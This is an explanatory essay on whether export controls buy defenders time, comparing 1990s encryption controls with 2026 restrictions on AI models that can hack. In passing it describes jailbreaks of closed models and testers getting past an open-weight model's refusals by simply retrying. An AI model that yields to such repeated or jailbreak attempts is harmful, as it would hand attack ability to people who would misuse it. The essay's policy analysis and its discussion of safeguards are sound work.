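# Whether restricting a spreading dual-use capability buys useful time: encryption export controls and frontier AI

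## What is restricted, and what it means to buy time

A dual-use capability can serve both harmful and protective ends. For example, someone who finds a flaw in software can either exploit it or fix it. Governments and companies sometimes restrict such a capability to gain time, even though they expect it to spread anyway. They are trying to slow its diffusion, which is its spread from its first holders to everyone who wants it. The United States controlled the export of strong encryption from the 1970s until 2000. In 2026, AI developers limited access to models with strong hacking ability, and for eighteen days in June the US government restricted two such models by order.

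### Encryption and key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to a well-made combination lock. A burglar who can't hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination after another. Cryptographers call trying keys this way brute force, and the work it takes depends on the key length, the number of bits (binary digits) in the key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so ten added bits multiply it by 1,024.

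A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. An attacker has to try half of them on average, or some 550 billion, to find the right one. In late 1995, a programmable chip that tested 30 million keys a second cost about $400 mounted on a card. At that rate, the search takes roughly 18,300 seconds, or five hours. A 56-bit key has sixteen more bits, so the same card takes 65,536 times as long, about 38 years. Attackers can shorten this time by dividing the search among as many chips as they can afford.

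| Key length | Possible keys | Average search, $10,000 of programmable chips | Average search, $10 million of custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 years | 6 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 7 × 10²¹ years | about 5 × 10¹⁶ years |

The search times for 40 and 56 bits come from Blaze and colleagues, and the 128-bit times are calculated from them by repeated doubling. The 128-bit times far exceed the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years, so the attacker's budget hardly matters at that length. All these times assume that the cipher has no shortcut, which Blaze and colleagues concede is rash. The risk of a shortcut is one reason many cryptographers want keys far longer than brute force alone would require. The lengths also apply only to ciphers that use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key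 ciphers, which use a different key for each, needed keys at least ten times as long for the same protection, so their key lengths are not comparable with these.

Encrypting with a 128-bit key also takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, so export-grade encryption (deliberately weakened, usually to 40 bits, so that US rules allowed its sale abroad) saved almost no computing. A key of fixed length gets easier to break as computing power gets cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, as it did then, each extra bit keeps a key secure for about another year and a half. Blaze and colleagues put the minimum key length for 1996 at 75 bits, and added about 14 more for data that had to stay secret for twenty years.

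### Exports that never leave the country

The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* defines an export licence as a government document that permits a specific export transaction. Most US exports don't need a licence, and the exporter has to work out whether a given product does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is usually the licensing agency for dual-use goods.

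BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include the release of "technology" or source code (a program as its programmers wrote it) to a foreign person inside the United States. The rule treats this "deemed export" as a shipment to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, because an engineer who studies a controlled design in California can reproduce it after returning home. Under BIS's rules, a conversation can count as a release, and so can seeing an item if that reveals the technology. An employer may therefore need a licence before showing a drawing to a foreign employee. The rule does not cover naturalised US citizens or US permanent residents, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains.

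Published material is mostly exempt from export controls, but encryption software has its own definition of "export". Posting controlled encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach counts as an export unless the publisher takes precautions against foreign downloads. This rule does not apply to publicly available source code that meets certain conditions.

It is much less clear whether typing a question to an AI model on someone else's computer counts as receiving an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate these users from the rest at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Miller (2026), in *Trump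 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the end of the controls on 30 June.

The order treated remote use as a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had taken the opposite position on cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, compares hosted models with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, although a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. A user of a hosted model sees even less, only the answers. The government's likely reply, according to the essay, is that answers alone can leak a capability, because a rival can train its own model on a large enough collection of them, a technique known as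 distillation.

### Closed models, open weights, safeguards

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are a very large set of numbers that hold what it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design has the whole working model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, classifies them by access to their weights, as closed or open-weight, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

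Whether a model's weights are public determines which safeguards can work. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban abusive users. Filters, monitoring and bans depend on controlling access, so they stop working once the weights are public. People who hold the weights can often undo the training too, and sometimes they don't need to. When AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Publication is also irreversible, because no one can recall the copies. A restricted release, in which the developer gives access to selected organisations for a time or indefinitely, is therefore only suitable for a closed model.

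The lag is the number of months between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. AISI estimated that the lag for hacking ability in mid-2026 was four to seven months.

Attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight version of a model if they can jailbreak the closed one, meaning get it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but it expected that someone eventually would, and it doubted that any developer could yet build a model that resists every attempt. It therefore aimed to make jailbreaks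 narrow or expensive and to watch for those that succeed, which is why it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. This is a developer's account of its own product, written on the day the government ordered the product restricted. However, the admission that the safeguards will sometimes fail is more believable because it goes against the company's interest.

### Flaws, exploits and the patch gap

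All large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider do things the programmers never intended. These are called security flaws, or vulnerabilities. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of one. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about.

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The company's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the flaw and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials that verify a website's identity. A fake bank site would then have looked genuine. Long keys are not enough for security because attacks like this one don't require guessing a key.

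A patch is a corrected version of the code that fixes a flaw. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it, then write and publish a patch. Users then install the patch or put it off. By convention, the maintainers have 90 days before the finder makes the details public. If a patch comes out sooner, Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team that looks for flaws, waits 30 days after the patch to publish the details, and Anthropic waits about 45 days, to give users time to update.

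Attackers can use those weeks too, because anyone who reads a patch can see where the flaw was. Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #32* warns that attackers watch the public source code of Google's browser and use new fixes to build exploits before the update reaches users. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when users install it. (The Chrome team measures only until the update ships, but a computer stays vulnerable until the update is installed.) Before the gap begins, someone has to write the fix, which took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. A month's head start in finding flaws can therefore provide much less than a month of protection.

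### Lead time

Lead time is the period in which defenders can use or prepare for a capability before attackers have it. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes a similar idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still build defences. The buffer starts when people learn what is coming, and they can do much of the preparation without access to the new capability. Power grid operators can rework their security practices, for example, and governments can plan how to recover from a large attack.

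Lead time is how long defenders can use a capability before attackers get it, which can be shorter than the delay a restriction imposes on attackers. Suppose a developer has a model that finds software flaws, and an equivalent open-weight model will appear in six months. If the developer releases its model to everybody today, without safeguards, attackers and defenders get it at the same time and nobody has a lead. If it gives the model only to fifty software makers, those fifty have a six-month lead. A hospital outside that group can't use the model early, but it can prepare, and it benefits from any fixes the fifty produce. If a licensing dispute keeps the fifty from using the model for the first four months, attackers still wait six months, but defenders have at most two months of early use.

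It takes separate evidence to establish how long a restriction delays attackers, whether defenders use the delay, and what harm the restriction does in the meantime. Attackers might be delayed for a full year, for example, while nobody fixes anything. The delay has to be measured against the date on which attackers would have had the capability anyway, from foreign suppliers, from open-weight models or by theft. Evidence that defenders used the delay includes patches installed and systems replaced. The harm falls on people who wanted the capability for protection and had to do without it or use a weaker version.

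### Who was meant to gain the time

Encryption is a defence that protects trade secrets, bank transfers and the control systems of power grids. It is dual-use because it also hides the messages of criminals and hostile governments. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a US policy of using export controls to deny foreign adversaries that secrecy. The council wanted the controls relaxed in steps but not abolished, partly because keeping some of them would "buy time" for the national security authorities to adjust. The time was therefore for the state's eavesdroppers, who were attackers in the narrow technical sense because they were trying to break encryption, even if they saw themselves as defending the country. The word "defender" thus fits the encryption controls badly unless one says who is defending what.

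Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of the restricted release of an AI model that finds software flaws, argues that the abilities that make such a model dangerous also make it valuable for repairing software. The first recipients included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The restriction was meant to buy time for defenders to fix flaws, which the company called "a head start".

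A day of delay also has different effects in the two cases. Encryption protects its user as soon as it is installed, so a day without the strong version leaves the user less protected for that day, which benefits eavesdroppers. A day's head start with a flaw-finding model protects no one until somebody reports the flaw, somebody else fixes it and users install the fix. After that, the protection lasts and extends to people who never had access to the model.

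## The case for a short delay that defenders use

Supporters of a short delay expect a dangerous capability to spread and want to hold it back just long enough for people to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made this case in 2025 against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep such capabilities from malicious users indefinitely. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she thinks restrictions can't work indefinitely, because a given level of capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year.

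### Why denial gets harder every year

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling price of AI capabilities to two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and better training methods halved the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Spending *i* dollars buys *h(i)* operations, which the training method turns into a model with performance *p = a(h(i))*. Both *h* and *a* rise over time, so a fixed budget buys a better model each year (the "performance effect") and a model of fixed quality costs less each year (the "access effect").

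Better hardware cuts training costs by a factor of about 1.4 a year and better methods by about 2.5. Together they cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell slightly more, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At a factor of 3.6 a year, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $10 million after 1.8 years and $1 million after 3.6. The cost of hacking ability may well fall at a different rate, but any steady decline eventually brings it within an attacker's budget.

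Attackers rarely have to wait that long, because they can download the weights once one well-funded developer catches up and publishes them. This is why the lag AISI measured for hacking ability was a matter of months.

Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets follows from these costs. A policy with a frontier target applies to the best models at the time. Export controls on chips can serve such a policy, because training a leading model takes a cluster of up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which is hard to hide. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to keep people from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. Chip controls are useless for that once a model with the ability can run on eight chips in somebody's basement.

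Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Hacking and biological weapons are fixed-capability problems, so a government that tried to deny them forever would have to intrude on more and more people while succeeding less often.

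One reply is that the performance effect keeps the leading developers ahead, so defenders could always use a stronger model than attackers have. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where an advanced model might find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt it works everywhere, because biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model can't compensate. Toner treats stronger defensive models as one useful measure among many.

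### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

A government or company can lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer in two ways. It can delay attackers' access to the capability through what Toner calls "limited, targeted nonproliferation efforts", such as keeping the newest models private while open equivalents lag behind. It can also warn people sooner by forecasting better.

Suppose a capability appears in a closed model in January and in an open-weight model in July. If people recognise the danger only when the closed model appears, they have six months to prepare. A reliable forecast made the previous July gives them twelve, without withholding a useful model from anyone. Toner thought this early warning had already come for biology. OpenAI had reported in early 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that work on countermeasures should start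 at once.

Some forecasts of this kind have been fairly accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the top score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview then reached 93%. But a hospital can't use a forecast of a coding score to work out which attacks to expect. Pilz and colleagues warn that a practical ability can appear abruptly even when a model's measured performance improves smoothly. AISI found that the April 2026 models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

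### What people could do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the preparations by where they act on the path from a capability's development, through its diffusion and use, to the initial harm and its wider impact. Measures that affect development or diffusion, such as a restricted release, are "capability-modifying". Adaptation covers everything that reduces the damage once the capability has spread. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions to limit warming and building sea walls to limit the damage from the warming that occurs.

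| What the measure acts on | Kind of measure | Example for an attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Capability-modifying | Releasing a model in stages |
| Use | Avoidance | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | Defence | Using AI to find and patch flaws |
| Impact | Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

Defenders can arrange backup power and legal agreements without access to a restricted model. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, but they consider restrictions imprecise. Limiting what a model knows about viruses, for example, might hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists who work on disease.

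They describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. Any of these steps can stall. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they have much less time to act on AI.

### Why defenders should go first

Finding and patching flaws is different because the restricted model is itself the best tool for the job. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall that in May 2025 they proposed giving early access to "keystone defenders", the organisations whose software everyone else depends on. Their examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and all three became partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing eleven months later.

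The argument for a short delay is that AI could find software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, much as Covid-19 patients arrived at hospitals faster than staff could treat them. Maintainers can't simply rush out fixes, because an untested fix can do serious damage, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did to airports in 2024. If a few defenders get the model first, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers start looking for them.

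Anthropic gave much the same reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April 2026, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In May it stated a second reason, which was that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The two reasons imply different end dates for the restriction. A restriction meant to give defenders a head start should last until they have made their repairs, whereas one meant to allow time for safeguards ends when the safeguards work, even if a water utility hasn't installed a single patch. That matters little unless the safeguards later fail and leave the utility exposed to attackers.

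AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have before open-weight models catch up. Toner has a broader group of defenders in mind. OpenAI wants to give more defenders access, and Ee and Kraprayoon contrast its tiered access for qualifying defenders with Anthropic's small cohort.

By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had joined other firms in urging everyone to use "the defenders' window". Their joint appeal, published by OpenAI as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, also asked governments to fund hands-on help for hospitals, water utilities and local authorities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies had signed besides the best-known ones, and that the signatories warned organisations they had only months to prepare. Many of these companies sell the AI and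 security tools they recommend, so their recommendation is weaker evidence than their estimate of the time left.

A case from December 2026 suits the argument better than Mythos Preview does. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods, and they defend the research by arguing that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". Defenders can switch to the existing US post-quantum standards, a set of newer ciphers built on different mathematics, without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Even so, the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement, and most organisations have far less money and expertise.

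### When the buffer is too short

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the adaptation too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. She is most pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Anthropic similarly acknowledged in its April announcement that defending the world's digital infrastructure "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

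Defenders of industrial systems face a tight schedule because operators install patches infrequently. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run such systems, in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. In most sectors, quarterly or less was normal. (IAPS is the think tank where Kraprayoon works, so supporters of early access know about this difficulty.) If a fix takes two weeks to write and a power plant updates every three months, a flaw can stay open for up to three and a half months after its discovery, even if the finder reports it immediately. If attackers get the capability after four months, the plant is certain to be safe only from flaws that defenders found in the first two weeks. If attackers get it after seven months, that period grows to three and a half months. Three extra months of delay can therefore help defenders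 a great deal, provided that they are already at work.

The patch gap is also becoming more dangerous. According to IAPS, the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. A plant that patches quarterly is exposed for most of that quarter, even if no attacker obtains the restricted model. Early access speeds up discovery, but Anthropic reported in May that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and fixing them. Finding more flaws during a head start can therefore leave organisations that patch slowly with more publicly known flaws they haven't fixed.

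The buffer could also end without warning. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, give reasons to take this seriously. A weaker model can close some of the gap with a stronger one by using more computing on each answer. One such technique brought a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, level with a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Software that gives a model tools and divides up its work can add further ability, and anybody can copy the recipe once it is published. Attackers could therefore reach a dangerous level with weights they downloaded months earlier, which a calendar based on the release dates of new models would not predict.

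Ee and Kraprayoon themselves worry that people will waste the time. They point to China, which kept Covid-19 out for about two years but left many elderly people unvaccinated, and then suffered a wave of deaths when it lifted its restrictions. They propose a government-backed programme that would decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools that a hospital or water utility can run, and send engineers to install them. IAPS found that the early Glasswing partners were mostly information technology firms and did not appear to include the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric.

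For a short delay to succeed, defenders must finish the essential repairs before attackers catch up, which includes installing patches at slow organisations as well as writing them at fast ones. The restriction itself must have given them some of that time, and the extra repairs it allowed must prevent more harm than the restriction causes to the defenders it shuts out.

Finally, the delay has to end, or it becomes the indefinite denial that Toner rejects. Toner and the people who argue for stopping proliferation may disagree less than it seems. When she pressed them, she often found that they wanted to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, which is roughly her own position.

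## The case for denying access as long as possible

A delay with a planned end only makes sense if defenders can get ready in time. Some people doubt that they can, and others think every extra month of denial is valuable even if nobody uses it to prepare. In the 1990s, US intelligence and police agencies wanted to hold back strong encryption for as long as they could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the same for AI that could help terrorists build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

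Neither group expects denial to be total or permanent. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less foreign traffic in the long run, but they still wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption. They needed some of that time to adjust, but each year of delay was also useful in itself. If a drug cartel started encrypting its calls in 1999 instead of 1996, eavesdroppers got three more years of readable calls. A fourth year would have been about as useful as the third, so there was no obvious date to stop.

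### What most targets use

Opponents of the encryption controls often said it was too late to restrict encryption, because anyone could download a strong cipher. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, replied that few people used what was available. Crowell (1997), in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell, Deputy Director, National Security Agency*, pointed out that tens of millions of commercial programs already contained encryption. But before two strangers can use it, each has to know which key belongs to the other, and somebody has to vouch for the keys and cancel stolen ones. Crowell thought that without such a system, a good cipher was like a "bank vault door on a cardboard box" and gave little protection.

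The agencies worried that encryption would be built into ordinary products. A smuggler often won't bother to install a separate program and persuade every partner to install it too. If the email program encrypts by default, even a careless smuggler is protected.

Barbara McNamara, Crowell's successor, made the argument most plainly in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Encryption Policy* (1999), the record of hearings on a bill to end the controls. She admitted that the NSA could not stop a determined adversary from getting strong encryption. For such adversaries it had "individual solutions to solve those individual problems", but no solution if everyone encrypted.

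Encryption that can be broken for a single message may still be impractical to break at the scale of wiretapping. In *Summary of Testimony of Robert S. Litt, Deputy Assistant Attorney General* (1997), Robert Litt of the Justice Department described a group that had needed 14,000 computers and more than four months to break one message with a 56-bit key. Wiretaps authorised by American courts in 1995 picked up over two million communications. Litt's example makes code-breaking look harder than it was, since Blaze and colleagues had estimated that $10 million of custom chips could break such a message in six minutes. But even at that speed, two million messages with different keys would take that machine 23 years.

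The exemptions followed the same reasoning. Banks abroad could buy the strongest American encryption because regulators could obtain their records in other ways. The NSA also examined products before export, so it would already know how a product worked if a criminal got hold of it.

Freeh (1997), in *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh, Director Federal Bureau of Investigation*, explained that export controls mainly served national security, while the police worried more about encryption inside the United States. The FBI wanted "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. This was a milder successor to the Clipper chip, a 1993 design for which federal agencies would have held the keys. Freeh granted that some criminals would use other encryption, but Litt expected many to use the standard product because it would be easy to get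 and because criminals also have to deal with banks.

Much of this was a forecast. According to Freeh's figures, encryption had frustrated the FBI's court-approved surveillance five times in 1995 and twelve times in 1996. Over three years, the share of the FBI's computer-related cases that involved encryption or password protection had risen from 2% to 7%.

The National Research Council committee, which was not defending the policy, agreed that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption abroad. American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign firms built encryption into general-purpose software. However, encryption wasn't widely used in the United States either, where people could legally buy it at any strength, so lack of interest must partly explain the slow uptake abroad. Export controls also couldn't affect the ciphers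 that major powers wrote for themselves. The agencies' argument was strongest for targets who lacked the skill or patience to conceal their communications well.

### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit the spread of a dual-use technology when it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. If it favours attackers but can only do local harm, they consider it debatable whether to limit it. They would let it spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers.

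They think that attacks on critical infrastructure meet both conditions. The makers of a browser such as Chrome can send out fixes quickly, but a water plant may be unable to stop for an update, or may depend on a program whose maker went out of business. A known flaw there can stay unfixed for years or even decades, so a six-month head start would help the plant little. This is their main disagreement with Toner, who expects adaptation to provide most of the protection.

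Hendrycks and colleagues propose a three-part plan for denying AI to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. The first part is to secure the chips, which they want governments to treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient of each advanced chip, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the owner had declared them. A chip could also estimate its own location from how long signals take to travel between it and several known points. Since no signal outruns light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the point that signalled it. The chip could then shut down if it was in the wrong country, or stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to be imperfect but to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers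 can deliver.

Developers would also have to secure their model weights against thieves and against employees who might publish them on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists, and an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies, and think that trying would do more harm than good. Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies, and a company that removed them would lose much of its talent.

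The remaining part is safeguards on publicly available models. Besides refusals and filters, Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to check who their customers are. A virologist with a legitimate project could then use abilities that an anonymous account could not, and the developer could cut off anyone who tried to misuse them. Denying these abilities only to unverified customers does much less harm to legitimate users than denying them to everyone, but it still excludes those who can't easily prove who they are.

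### Why release is different from other mistakes

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but once it publishes them, it can't recall the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues call published weights "irreversibly proliferated". They fear publication more than theft by a rival superpower because published weights could reach terrorists, who are far more likely than a government to use a biological weapon.

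A developer can have reason to delay publishing a model even when the model is probably harmless. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model would make a catastrophe possible, and six more months of testing would show whether it does. Publishing now gains six months of benefits at a 5% risk of the catastrophe. Waiting is better if the catastrophe would be more than twenty times as bad as those benefits are good. That is easy to believe of a pandemic but much harder to believe of a rise in credit card fraud.

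However, the argument assumes that nobody else will publish an equivalent model during those six months. Waiting can also do permanent damage, for instance if attackers hack a hospital through a flaw that an open model would have helped its staff find.

### Chips, weights and mathematics

Encryption was hard to control because a cipher is mathematics. The National Research Council observed that people could carry an algorithm across a border in their heads or send it in a letter. A disk with an encryption program on it looked like any other disk, and anyone abroad who had one copy could make any number of others.

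Training a leading AI model takes many advanced chips as well as knowledge. Few companies can make those chips, and big data centres are visible from space. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and conclude that whoever controls the chips largely controls the capability. Closed models are also easier to control than encryption programs were in 1995, because customers can use a closed model without getting a copy of it, as buyers of those programs did.

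But the comparison with uranium holds only until a model's weights get out, because chip controls can't stop someone from using the model on eight chips in a basement, as in Toner's example. The proposal therefore requires every developer that can train a dangerous model, including those in China, to keep the weights private. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would agree out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear materials. So far, Chinese companies still publish weights, including those of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

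Chips may also matter less than they did. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek compensated for scarce hardware by using memory better and training on synthetic data, and that smuggling is reportedly widespread. US policy was also inconsistent when the piece appeared in April. President Trump had relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while Congress was considering a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify where their chips are. Even so, Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese firms. It recommends combining limits on computing power with checks on who uses advanced models and for what, which is fairly close to what Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

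### What happened under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through an informal committee called CoCom. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China.

The list of controlled goods keeps growing. CoCom was supposed to cover only technology of military value, but almost any advanced technology has some. By the 1970s, American officials wanted to control manufacturing know-how as well as products, and in the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on restricting personal computers that were on sale all over the world. Members of Congress looked for embarrassing exports, which made officials cautious about removing anything from the list. The controls on China have grown similarly. In October 2023 the US government extended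 its licensing requirements to 43 more countries, and in June 2026 it applied export controls to the use of two finished AI models. A longer list means more licences to process and gives more firms a reason to cheat.

Another lesson is that the target gets much of the technology anyway. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire it. Japan's Toshiba Machine initially refused to sell the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. A Leningrad shipyard used Toshiba's machines to make propellers so quiet that NATO could no longer track the submarines fitted with them. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet lag mostly to central planning, which gave factories little reason to adopt the technology that spies obtained. China is far better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains.

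The controls also caused political crises between the United States and its allies when Washington, frustrated by weak enforcement, imposed its own rules on foreign companies. Lind and Mastanduno expect such crises to be harder to avoid now, because America's partners trade much more with China than they ever did with the Soviet Union and feel less threatened by China.

### What a leaky control can still do

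Supporters of denial can accept most of this history and still think CoCom was worthwhile. Lind and Mastanduno cite Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisitions and concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the Soviet economy. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. That is a serious loss, but a military planner would still prefer a four-year lead to none. The historian Chris Miller says the present controls can "throw sand in the gears".

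This defence works best for competition between states, where relative position matters most. It is weaker for terrorism, because an unpatched water plant is just as exposed to a two-year-old hacking model as to a new one.

A leaky control can still help against terrorists if it reduces the number of groups that get the capability. Suppose a hundred groups would each have a 1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year if they had the capability. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a control keeps the capability from ninety of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. Chip smuggling spreads the capability gradually, since each shipment supplies only one buyer. Published weights are available to all hundred groups at once, which puts the chance back at 63%.

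## The case for open access and stronger defences

Opponents of restriction doubt that controls on software would keep a dangerous capability from ninety out of a hundred terrorist groups, though a control that did would be well worth having. A criminal can ignore a licence, lie to get past a safeguard or download a foreign model, so they expect restrictions to mostly limit people who obey them, including those who protect hospitals and banks. Opponents would rather give defenders the best tools and focus on making targets harder to attack.

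Some of these critics ask only that everyone be able to use closed models, which developers can still monitor. Others also defend open weights.

### Relying on one barrier

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should reject "nonproliferation" and invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough for the government to stop companies from selling some of it.

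Their main objection is that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. If someone steals the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a model, the protection fails everywhere at once, and a society that trusted the barrier has built little else. Defences nearer the target tend to fail one at a time. Someone who sends fraudulent emails to steal passwords has to get past spam filters, browser warnings, the operating system's security features and trained staff. Suppose each of these four stops half of the attacks that reach it. About 6% get through, and if one defence fails completely, 12.5% do. A single barrier that stops 95% does slightly better until it fails, and then it stops nothing. (Real defences aren't fully independent, since one good trick may beat several of them.)

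Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, expect enforcement to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper. A government that still wanted to stop the capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, and whether they would, for example, limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

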